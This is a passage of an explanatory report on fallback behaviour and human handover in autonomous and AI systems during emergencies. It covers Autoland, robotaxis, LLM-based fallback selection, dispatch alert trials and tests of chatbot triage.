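Suppose a car approaches a parked ambulance at 15 m/s, and a paramedic may step out from behind it. The car's sensors would detect the paramedic only from 15 metres away. With the same delay and brakes as before, the car needs 12 + 22.5 = 34.5 metres to stop, so a reactive car would hit the paramedic at about 14 m/s. A proactive car would slow down before the ambulance, to a speed at which it can stop within 15 metres:

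0.8v + v²/10 ≤ 15

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Slowing down delays the car by a second or two if nobody steps out.

A proactive planner finds such speeds by building a tree of possible futures. In one branch a paramedic appears, and in another the road stays clear. The planner searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, subject to two rules:

- the car must stay safe in every branch;
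- two branches must use the same actions until the car has the information to tell them apart.

The second rule makes the car slow down in both branches, because the car cannot detect whether someone is behind the ambulance until it gets there. It can then brake or speed up again.

The tree grows quickly. Three possible events at each of five steps produce 243 branches, so planners keep only the plausible ones and look only a few seconds ahead. Zheng and colleagues recommend covering the time after that by requiring every branch to end in a state from which a reactive fallback can keep the car safe indefinitely. Each method then makes up for the other's main weakness, because the planner keeps the car away from hopeless states and the fallback takes over where the plan ends.

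The review finds that engineers mostly handle internal faults reactively and increasingly handle the behaviour of other road users proactively. It defines a contingency as a "known unknown", an event that designers can foresee without knowing when it will happen. A paramedic behind an ambulance fits that definition. For kinds of events that nobody anticipated, it finds that current methods rely heavily on trials rather than formal guarantees.

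### The Colorado landing

When the King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado in December 2025, the immediate danger was lack of oxygen. At 25,000 feet, slightly higher than the aircraft was flying, a person without a mask typically has three to five minutes of useful consciousness, according to the training school BGS's account of the event, *Autoland in Practice*. A pilot who is already confused may not press a button in that time, so an emergency system for this danger needs an automatic trigger.

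AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest account. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that Autoland and a related function, Emergency Descent Mode, engaged when cabin pressure fell below a set level. When the FAA certified Autoland in 2020, Aerospace America described a slightly different trigger, a pressure fault that the pilot has not addressed after a certain period. The operator did not say in its statement whether the crew had time to cancel the activation.

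The King Air flew a wide circle southeast of Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport before lining up with runway 30R. Autoland broadcast its messages on the emergency and tower frequencies. The tower controller treated the plane as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. Autoland normally lowers the flaps and landing gear on the approach, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

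The pilots did try to report the problem by radio. Ryan Barstad, who was flying nearby, told AIN he heard someone on the emergency frequency who seemed to be wearing an oxygen mask report a loss of pressure. Niles reports in *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* that recordings match this account and indicate that the crew could not change to the controllers' frequencies while Autoland was engaged. The tower therefore kept hearing that the pilot was incapacitated while at least one pilot was speaking on another channel.

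The crew could have switched Autoland off. Leaving it on seems reasonable in those conditions, although the explanation for it comes from the operator, and Niles noted that the pilots had made no public statement.

*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports that the FAA opened an investigation and that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, was gathering information to decide whether to open one. Neither agency seems to have published findings since. Until one does, the claim that the system worked exactly as designed rests mainly on statements from the operator and Garmin, both of which have an interest in it.

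### Certifying a fallback without emergency data

The FAA certified Autoland without a record of its performance in real emergencies, because none could have existed yet. The case for approving a learned robotaxi controller with no experience of fire scenes would be much weaker.

One reason is that Autoland's decisions follow rules that engineers wrote. In Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, Garmin's engineers describe decision trees and algorithms that give different weights to factors such as the weather on the way and at the airport. The system looks for a long and wide enough runway with a suitable satellite-guided approach, and chooses one in about 0.3 seconds. Engineers can check such rules against any combination of runway, wind and distance without waiting for a real emergency.

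The flying is also ordinary, because a pilot fainting does not change the aircraft or the runway. Garmin could therefore run realistic tests whenever it wanted by pressing the button in a healthy aircraft. Avionics News (2021) reports thousands of flight hours and an even larger number of successful landings before certification. A fire, however, changes the road, the visibility and the behaviour of people nearby, so a thousand trips on ordinary streets would teach engineers little about how a car handles a fire scene.

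Garmin also limited the situations the system has to handle. According to the company's website, cited by Sweeney and Ali, Autoland does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or has flight controls that cannot move freely. These limits exclude many of the emergencies for which data would be scarce.

The remaining reason is that Autoland is judged against a flight without a working pilot. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the safety case assumed an incapacitated crew, which Garmin's Phil Straub called "post-catastrophic". Because passengers have little chance of a safe landing without a pilot, Garmin could certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. In 2020 a Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for routine landings would be "much tougher" to certify.

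How good a fallback Autoland is depends on who would otherwise land the plane. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Autoland lands safely 99% of the time, passengers without a pilot 10% of the time, and a healthy crew 99.99% of the time. With no pilot, Autoland reduces the risk of a crash from 90% to 1%. If a healthy crew relied on it completely, the risk would rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

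The Colorado flight was in between, because the pilots were conscious and watching the system but in a difficult situation. Locking the radio does no harm in the assumed case, where the crew is unconscious, but here it stopped the pilots from speaking to the tower. Straub told The Air Current that Garmin was learning from the event, and the publication reported that the company was revisiting some of its assumptions.

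A fallback also depends on the people around it. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority issued *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (October 2024) as a safety notice to aerodromes, air traffic services and pilots. A city that permits robotaxis could similarly tell fire crews how the cars behave after they stop.

### Letting a large model choose

Written rules work for Autoland because one response, landing at a good airport, suits nearly every case. A delivery drone may have several fallbacks, and the right one depends on what unusual situation it encounters. Researchers have therefore tried using large language models to choose the fallback while the machine is running, since these models contain some general knowledge of fires, floods and police cordons.

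Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) proposed AESOP, a system with a fast stage and a slow one, in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. The fast stage uses a language model to turn the current observation into a list of numbers, compares it with lists from ordinary operation, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. After an alarm, the slow stage uses a large language model to reason about the scene and either let the machine continue or select one of several fallbacks that engineers prepared in advance. The fast stage detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned about each scene, even when it used a fairly small model.

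Because the slow stage takes time, AESOP's planner works proactively, keeping every prepared fallback possible until the model's answer is known. Suppose a drone flying at 5 m/s can land on a roof behind it or in a field ahead, and the model needs three seconds to answer. At that speed the drone would travel 15 metres before the answer came, which might be too far to return to the roof on its remaining battery. The planner would slow the drone down to keep both sites within reach.

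*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does most of its slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal operation, models that handle both images and text occasionally identify places the machine could retreat to and ways it could fail. When a monitor triggers the fallback, FORTRESS uses this information to mark unsafe areas, such as the space around a fire, and quickly plans a path that avoids them. The team tested it on data from a walking robot, in simulation and on a real drone. It classified places as safe or unsafe more accurately than slower models consulted only after the alarm.

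Both designs handle the timing condition well, but their guarantees are narrow. A planner can guarantee that the drone can reach the roof, but not that the roof is a sensible place to land, because that judgement comes from an unverified model. AESOP can choose only from its list, and FORTRESS may have prepared for the wrong failures. If the model runs in a data centre, the fallback also depends on a network that the emergency may have taken down. A team using either approach should add a fixed default for when the model's answer is late or missing.

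### Improvising a response

In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) use the novelty score to choose actions instead of relying on prepared fallbacks. They reason that if unfamiliar situations tend to be dangerous, an action that makes the scene more familiar should usually make it safer.

The score is the reconstruction error of a network trained on camera images from a simulated street without obstacles. The software fits a curve to the last 15 errors and extends it seven steps ahead. If at least the last three predicted values are above a threshold, the emergency method takes over the throttle, brake and steering for 30 steps, less than two seconds in total.

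At each step the method tries an action, measures how fast the error is rising or falling, and updates a statistical model of how actions affect that rate, which it uses to pick the next action. In the first few steps it favours actions it has little data on, and after that it relies on what has worked. It gives older measurements less weight because the scene changes as the car moves. The method uses the rate instead of the error because sometimes no action can reduce the error. Braking in front of a wall, for instance, only makes the error rise more slowly.

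The team tested nine scenes with stationary obstacles, such as a vending machine or a parked car:

| Response | Collisions avoided at 20 km/h | Collisions avoided at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Maguire and colleagues' method | 71% | 68.8% |
| Random actions | 24% | 25% |
| No action | 0% | 0% |

The method is clearly better than chance, but its success rate ranged from 25% to 90% across scenes. It did worst on curved roads with wide obstacles.

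Simply braking would be a more demanding comparison. In the 20 km/h tests, the software detected obstacles about 8 metres away on average. Braking at 5 m/s², a car at that speed stops in about 3 metres, so it could wait almost 0.9 seconds and still stop in time. This rough calculation ignores late detections and any difference in the simulated brakes, but it suggests that a fixed braking rule might have done better in these scenes than an improvised response. The paper's stated aim was to demonstrate the principle rather than to build the best obstacle avoidance.

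A familiar camera view also does not reliably mean that the situation is safe. The error dropped sharply when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. In the simulator, this usually meant the car had avoided the obstacle. On a real street, the error would also drop if a person fell in front of the bumper, where the camera can't see them.

Improvising makes most sense when every prepared response has failed or none exists. Even then, a car has little time to experiment and may not be able to undo a bad first attempt. A slow underwater robot with room around it would be better suited to improvising.

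### A simple filter for a learned planner

A less ambitious option is to keep the learned planner and block its unsafe outputs. In *Risk-Guided Diffusion*, Thakker, Patnaik and colleagues (2025) tested this at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for robots that may one day explore other planets and moons. Signals to the moons they are considering take nearly 50 minutes each way, so the robot cannot wait for advice, and there are no data from the terrain it will cross. A robot in a collapsed tunnel has similar problems.

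The learned planner, NoMaD, proposes a path from camera images and a picture of the goal. It uses *diffusion*, which starts with random points and refines them in steps. A separate physics-based program maps the ground's shape and estimates each path's risk as CVaR, the average penalty across the worst outcomes. A path is acceptable only if its CVaR is below a limit that the user sets. Suppose a slope carries a penalty of 1 nine times out of ten and 20 the rest of the time. Its ordinary average is 2.9, but the average of the worst 10% is 20, so a planner using CVaR is much more likely to avoid the slope.

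The team compared two ways of using the risk map. The *safety filter* lets NoMaD finish generating its path, then cuts the path off at the last point before the first predicted collision. The *guided* version checks the path at every refinement step and moves it back into the safe area whenever it leaves.

| Setting | Version | Safety failures | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | NoMaD as released | 100% | 0% |
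| Simulation | NoMaD with extra training | 50% | 46.7% |
| Simulation | NoMaD with safety filter | 0% | 46.7% |
| Simulation | Guided | 0% | 50% |
| Mars Yard, easy | NoMaD with extra training | 30% | 70% |
| Mars Yard, easy | Guided | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| Mars Yard, hard | NoMaD with extra training | 48.6% | 25.9% |
| Mars Yard, hard | Guided | 14.3% | 23.1% |

The Mars Yard is JPL's outdoor test ground. A safety failure means that the robot fell or stepped on a high-risk hazard. The extra training on about an hour of driving data helped a lot, but the robot still failed in half of the simulated runs until the risk map eliminated those failures.

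Thakker and colleagues expected guidance to outperform the filter by more than the slight margin they found in simulation. They attribute the small benefit to NoMaD's limited range of alternative paths, which leaves guidance little to choose from, and they expect a larger one with better models. The simulation percentages are consistent with 30 runs per version, which would make the difference a single run. The team did not test the filter in the Mars Yard, so nobody knows whether it would have matched the guided version on real ground.

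The result gives buyers a reason to try the simplest safety layer first. Cutting a path short is easy to understand and verify, and it works with whichever planner the supplier installs later. But it does not help the robot finish its task, so a rescue team would have a robot that rarely falls but often fails to reach its goal. On the hard course, even the guided robot reached its goal in less than a quarter of the trials, often because it lost sight of the goal while avoiding obstacles.

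### When the emergency breaks the fallback

The main objection to all these designs is that engineers verify a fallback for known conditions, and an emergency may have changed those conditions. Hodge and colleagues write that nobody can assume safety guarantees hold once a system is outside its operational design domain, so a fallback that starts there is running in conditions its proof does not cover.

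Each fallback depends on particular assumptions:

| Fallback | What it assumes | What could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | Normal grip, and a safe place to stop | Firefighting foam, rising water |
| Autoland | Satellite positioning, working flight controls, enough fuel | Jamming, damage to the aircraft |
| JPL's risk map | An accurate map of the ground, and no danger in standing still | Rubble that shifts, a spreading fire |
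| AESOP | A suitable option on the list | An event that makes every option unsafe |
| Maguire and colleagues' method | Familiar scenes are safer | A hazard that leaves the camera's view |

The braking car's monitor switches at 56 metres, a distance calculated on the assumption that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². If foam on the road reduces this to 2 m/s², stopping takes 16 + 100 = 116 metres. The car then hits the hazard at about 15.5 m/s, even though the monitor switches on time, the brake controller works as designed, and the designers' proof is still correct for a dry road.

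The objection also affects how a team should measure reliability. Suppose a fallback works in 99.9% of ordinary situations but only half the time in thick smoke. If smoke causes 30% of the alarms, the fallback works about 85% of the time when the system needs it (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 99.9%). A supplier who tests the fallback by triggering it at random moments on clear days will report 99.9%. The buyer should ask for test results from the conditions that set off the alarm.

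Verified fallbacks are still useful. The complex controller depends on the same grip and visibility, and also on training data that may contain nothing like the current scene. A simple fallback relies on fewer assumptions, and engineers can write them down, which is rarely possible for a large learned model. In some emergencies, all of those assumptions still hold, as Autoland's do when a pilot faints.

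Once a team has listed its assumptions, it can allow for some of them being wrong. If the car might meet foam, the monitor can calculate the recoverable set for braking at 2 m/s² instead of 5. The car then has to recognise hazards at 116 metres or slow down. If its sensors are reliable only to 56 metres, it would have to keep below about 13.4 m/s, or 48 km/h. That limit would be too strict to impose on every dry road in the city, but it is reasonable near a reported fire.

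The system can also check some assumptions while running. A drone can compare its satellite position with readings from its other sensors before it relies on satellites to fly home. Grip is harder to check, because a car may be unable to measure how slippery the road is until it brakes hard.

Designers can also prepare several fallbacks, each needing less working equipment than the one before. A drone might fly home if it has positioning, land directly below if it has only a height reading and power, and release a parachute if it has neither. The parachute could bring the drone down on someone, so the drone should use it only when the other options are unavailable. Each fallback needs its own trigger and should be tested separately, with the equipment that the previous fallback relied on switched off.

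Some states have no safe fallback. A car travelling at 20 m/s that detects a person 10 metres ahead is in the inevitable failure set if it cannot steer around them, and with a 0.8-second delay it reaches the person before the brakes act. The designer's only real option is to make the car slow down earlier, wherever people might appear that close ahead.

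## Dividing decisions between the system and people

A self-driving car that has to brake within a second can't wait for human input, but many emergency decisions leave time for it. When dispatch software has low confidence in its assessment of a call, it can act on that assessment or pass the call to a dispatcher, who will probably judge it better but take longer. The team has to decide in advance when the software should hand over a call.

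### The deferral rule

The system should hand over a decision when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the harm done by the delay:

(h − m) × L > D(t)

Here *h* is the probability that the person decides correctly, *m* is the probability that the machine does, *L* is the harm of a wrong decision, and *D(t)* is the harm done by waiting a time *t* for the person's answer.

Suppose software is deciding whether a caller needs an ambulance at once. In this invented example, the software is right 80% of the time, a dispatcher is right 95% of the time, and a wrong decision does 100 units of harm. Handing the decision to a dispatcher therefore prevents (0.95 − 0.80) × 100 = 15 units of harm on average, but each minute of waiting does 4 units. If a dispatcher answers in 30 seconds, the wait does 2 units of harm, and the software should hand over. If the answer takes five minutes, the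 wait does 20 units, and the software should decide. The two options are equal when the wait is 3 minutes 45 seconds.

The team can also write the rule as a threshold for how likely the software is to be right about each call. The software should hand over any call on which that likelihood is below 93% with a 30-second wait, or below 75% with a five-minute wait. A fixed threshold would therefore be wrong for much of the day in a control room where waiting times vary.

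The software's 80% accuracy figure comes from familiar calls. If a novelty detector flags a call and the software's accuracy on such calls is only 60%, handing the call to the dispatcher gains 35 units and is worth a wait of up to 8 minutes 45 seconds. The dispatcher may also find the call harder than usual, so *h* has to be the dispatcher's accuracy on the calls the software hands over, not on all calls.

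The system can often act provisionally while it waits for a person to decide. If the software sends an ambulance while a dispatcher keeps questioning the caller, the wait does much less harm, though the ambulance will occasionally make a needless trip.

### The Copenhagen trial

A handover also works in the other direction, when software advises a person who makes the decision. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this helps. The software processed emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software could alert the dispatcher.

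The software recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests among 169,049 calls, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But it also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls, compared with 0.4% for dispatchers. Because arrests are rare, only 17.8% of its alerts were correct.

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When the software flagged a call, a random-number program assigned it to one of two groups. In the alert group, a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the control group, the software recorded the time of the alert but did not display it. Dispatchers could ignore a warning, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The researchers then removed the false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed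 arrests.

| Result | Control group | Alert group |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 336 | 318 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

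The difference was small partly because dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5% of those without help. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the gain would have been 9.5 points, slightly less than the 10-point difference the researchers had assumed when they planned the size of the trial.

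The alerts also came only slightly before dispatchers recognised an arrest themselves. Dispatchers in the control group recognised an arrest about 22 seconds after the software had flagged it, while those shown the alert took 20 seconds.

Dispatchers still missed 22 arrests despite a correct alert. They had good reason to doubt the alerts, because more than four in five were false. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have trained dispatchers more in using the tool, and that it needs to raise fewer false alerts. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions, so a dispatcher who disagreed with an alert had nothing to check it against. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from earlier alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which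 would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

More training might have saved some of the 22, but the limited room for improvement probably matters most to anyone designing a similar tool. A buyer should ask how many of the cases now missed by people the software would flag, because overall accuracy does not show this.

### Call handling since the trial

Language software has improved greatly since 2019, but the Copenhagen trial still seems to be the only randomised test of such an alert. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, included only three studies on recognising cardiac arrests and activating the emergency response.

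The main change is that software now talks to callers itself, mostly on non-emergency lines. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that an automated call-taker in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months. A staff member checks its work. The company that supplies it serves more than 60 agencies. In Norfolk, Virginia, software handles over 40% of non-emergency calls, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. The city's emergency-line manager hopes this will speed up emergency responses but gave no data to show that it has.

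These figures measure how much work the software takes on, but not how often it makes a dangerous mistake. The worst mistake would be to keep talking to someone who has rung the non-emergency line about an emergency. Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* reports that the county made recognising such calls a requirement when choosing the system it launched in March 2026. A buyer should ask how many emergencies arrived on the non-emergency line, how many the software passed on, and how long it took to pass them on.

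New Orleans goes further and lets software answer some 911 calls. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* reports that the software takes calls made within 200 metres of a crash the city has already logged. If callers are reporting the same crash, the software tells them help is coming and that they can hang up unless they were in the crash or can add something new. It handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about one crash.

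The New Orleans emergency communications district says it audited every call during the trial phase and that all were "processed properly", but it did not define the phrase. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that the software screens these calls only when human call-takers are unavailable. That makes the arrangement easier to defend under the deferral rule, because callers would otherwise be left waiting. The remaining danger is a second emergency close to the first, such as a bystander collapsing while watching.

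Software may soon coach callers through resuscitation too. UC San Diego reports that ChatCPR, an AI agent built for this, scored 100% on checklists based on medical guidelines and did better than dispatchers in recordings of real 911 calls. The comparison used only 12 calls, according to Labcompare's *AI Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in CPR Coaching for Bystanders*. It also couldn't test whether callers would misunderstand the software or put the phone down, so the researchers are right to want real-world trials next.

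### A chatbot's advice on urgency

A dispatcher can correct call-handling software, but when someone asks a health chatbot about their symptoms, there may be no clinician to correct it. The chatbot can hand the case to a clinician only by telling the patient to seek care, so it fails to hand over the case when it *under-triages*, or recommends less urgent care than the patient needs.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the team ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

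In the emergencies, 33 of the 64 responses (51.6%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But the 64 responses came from only four case descriptions covering two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including strokes and severe allergic reactions, none of the chatbot's 128 responses recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would miss emergencies in general.

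Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble when there was an "element of time" and misjudged how long a patient could wait. In one response about asthma, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played the sign down partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

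OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower disputed the method, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The test required a single-letter answer and did not allow clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this format matters. They gave the original case descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. They then changed the wording, the form of the answer, or both. On the same four emergency descriptions, the under-triage rates were:

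| Wording | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

According to the paper, all the prose answers to the rewritten cases that were scored as under-triage told the patient to be seen the same day. The four-level scale has no same-day option, so the language models that scored the answers put them in the 24–48 hour category. Many of the answers depended on something the patient could check. For example, they told the patient to go to hospital if their blood sugar was high. Under the deferral rule, a check like this is often a good choice because it takes a few minutes and may settle the question.

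In an earlier version of the paper, the team claimed that natural conversation fixes the models' triage, but they withdrew the claim after prose answers to the rewritten cases scored slightly worse overall than letter answers. They also acknowledge that the models generated new answers for each format, so the study cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

The criticism makes 51.6% unreliable as a headline figure, but ChatGPT Health still under-triaged the asthma case in 15 of 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms. Most answers from the other models also recommended less than emergency care, in every format. However, the physician who audited the second study doubted that this patient had to go to an emergency department, so the correct answer is in dispute. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test with several turns of conversation and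 scripted patient replies, which would answer much of OpenAI's objection.

Other tests of chatbots give very different results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models, now fairly old, on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best model gave the same urgency level as the physicians 61.7% of the time.

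The mix of cases also affects the score. The six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* were right 89% of the time, but half the cases needed immediate hospital care, so a program that always recommended it would have scored 50%. A buyer needs the under-triage rate for emergencies and the number of different conditions used to measure it.

### The Austin school bus

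An autonomous system can hand a decision to a person at the right moment and still receive a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case from 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

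The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four human-driven vehicles had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo car. There was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain what the worker could see or why the answer was wrong. The mistake was one of a series. In December, Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, a figure reported in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another in Austin on 25 March.

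The deferral rule supports asking for help here, because the car was already stationary and waiting did almost no harm. The weakness was that one wrong word could move the car from a safe state into a dangerous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's sensors make it 90% likely that the signals are active, and that a remote worker is right 95% of the time. The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is:

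(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

The car should therefore stay where it is, even though the worker is more reliable than its sensors. If a second worker also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 2%, assuming the two workers' mistakes were independent. But two people looking at the same unclear picture might well make the same mistake.

The wording of the question also matters. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean either that it was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have given the car more to compare with its own sensor data.

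### What people find difficult

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for problems the machine has not flagged. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on medical advice from language models whatever its quality. The Copenhagen dispatchers made the opposite mistake when they missed 22 of 318 cardiac arrests (6.9%) despite a correct alert.

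The Copenhagen trial could not have shown much automation bias, because it compared only calls with correct alerts. A dispatcher who relied on the software would be most likely to miss an arrest when no alert appeared, and the software failed to flag 15% of all arrests. A service should track how well its staff recognise the arrests such a tool misses, both before and after introducing it.

Software can also give too much weight to what people tell it. In the ChatGPT Health test, some cases had two acceptable levels of urgency. When relatives or friends played down the symptoms in these cases, the share of responses in which the recommendation changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of these responses stayed within the acceptable range, but any system meant to learn from bystanders whether a situation is serious could be swayed in the same way.

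*Loss of practice* is the decline in a person's skill when a machine takes over most of a task. In the Copenhagen figures, about one call in 150 was a cardiac arrest, so a dispatcher who answers 3,000 calls a year would hear about 20. If software handled every arrest it recognised and left the others to dispatchers, each dispatcher would hear only about three a year, probably the least typical ones, since the software had missed them. Regular simulated calls, or shifts without the software, would give dispatchers practice and show whether their recognition rate is falling.

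People also need time to understand the situation. In *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, a pilot study with six simulated arrests, dispatchers took between 50 seconds and 3 minutes 48 seconds to recognise the arrest. They spent part of that time getting a description from the caller, so a remote adviser with live video may be faster.

A supplier who promises an answer "within 30 seconds" may mean only that someone will pick up. In the invented ambulance example, a dispatcher might pick up after 30 seconds but need another three and a half minutes to understand the call. Handing over would gain 15 units, but the four-minute delay would lose 16, so it would be slightly worse than letting the software decide.

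### When seconds count

The case for letting a machine act alone is clearest when no person could respond in time. The NTSB describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. A remote worker called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. The car could not have waited for advice before braking, but once it had stopped, a person had time to decide what it should do next.

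People can also lose the benefit of a good system by not acting on its alerts. If dispatchers had followed every Copenhagen alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across the two groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac-arrest response, an increase of 2.7% in emergency dispatches. A service with spare ambulances might reasonably accept those roughly 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. Sending the ambulance automatically would get most of this benefit without waiting for a dispatcher to agree, although someone would still have to persuade the caller to start chest compressions.

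People don't reliably follow their own procedures either. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that dispatchers in Denmark's capital region alerted nearby volunteers in only 57% of eligible cardiac arrests. Software that alerted volunteers whenever a dispatcher recorded an arrest would be more consistent.

The case against letting the machine act alone is that the deferral rule depends on an estimate of the machine's accuracy, which is least reliable in an unfamiliar situation. The machine may be wrong and show no sign of it. Software also tends to repeat a mistake, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma case, whereas a different dispatcher might notice what a colleague had missed. A machine that slows down early or sends help provisionally can sometimes give the person minutes instead of seconds to decide.

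A good default is to let the machine make its response more cautious on its own but require a person's approval to make it less cautious. Dispatch software could send an ambulance without approval but not cancel one, and a robotaxi could stop for a school bus but, when unsure, would need approval to pass it. Since a person can also be wrong, as in Austin, the machine should request confirmation when the person's answer strongly conflicts with its evidence.

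This default has exceptions. Stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, and New Orleans accepts the risk of telling some callers they can hang up because this keeps lines free for others. Sending an ambulance is cautious only while there are ambulances to spare. When nearly all of them are in use, each false alert may delay help for someone else, so the software should then also need a dispatcher's agreement to send one, if a dispatcher is free to answer.

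## Preparing for many failures at once

Having a robotaxi stop and request help is cautious only if someone is free to respond. On an ordinary day someone usually is, because the cars have problems at different times. In a city-wide emergency, hundreds of cars can have the same problem within the same hour.

In a *common-cause failure*, one event makes many units, or a unit and its backup, fail together. Average failure rates don't reveal this danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of being stuck at any moment. If the cars get stuck independently, about eight are stuck at a time, and the number almost never exceeds 20. Now suppose instead that 0.5% of the cars are stuck on 99 days out of 100, and 50% on the remaining day. The average is still about eight, but on the bad day 400 cars are stuck.

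Backups suffer in the same way. If a part and its backup each fail 1% of the time, and do so independently, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each one's failures come from an event that disables both, the chance becomes:

0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.11%

That is about eleven times as high. Engineers call the shared fraction, here a tenth, the *beta factor*.

### The San Francisco blackout

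On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) each described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The transportation agency also wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency-management departments.

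The first traffic lights went dark at about noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company says the cars had no notable problems at dark lights for the first few hours. But when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car was blocking traffic there, and the firefighters had to move it to let other crews in. The city's filing does not explain why the car had stopped.

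At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because some of its facilities had lost power. Around the same time, the city's 911 dispatchers started phoning Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

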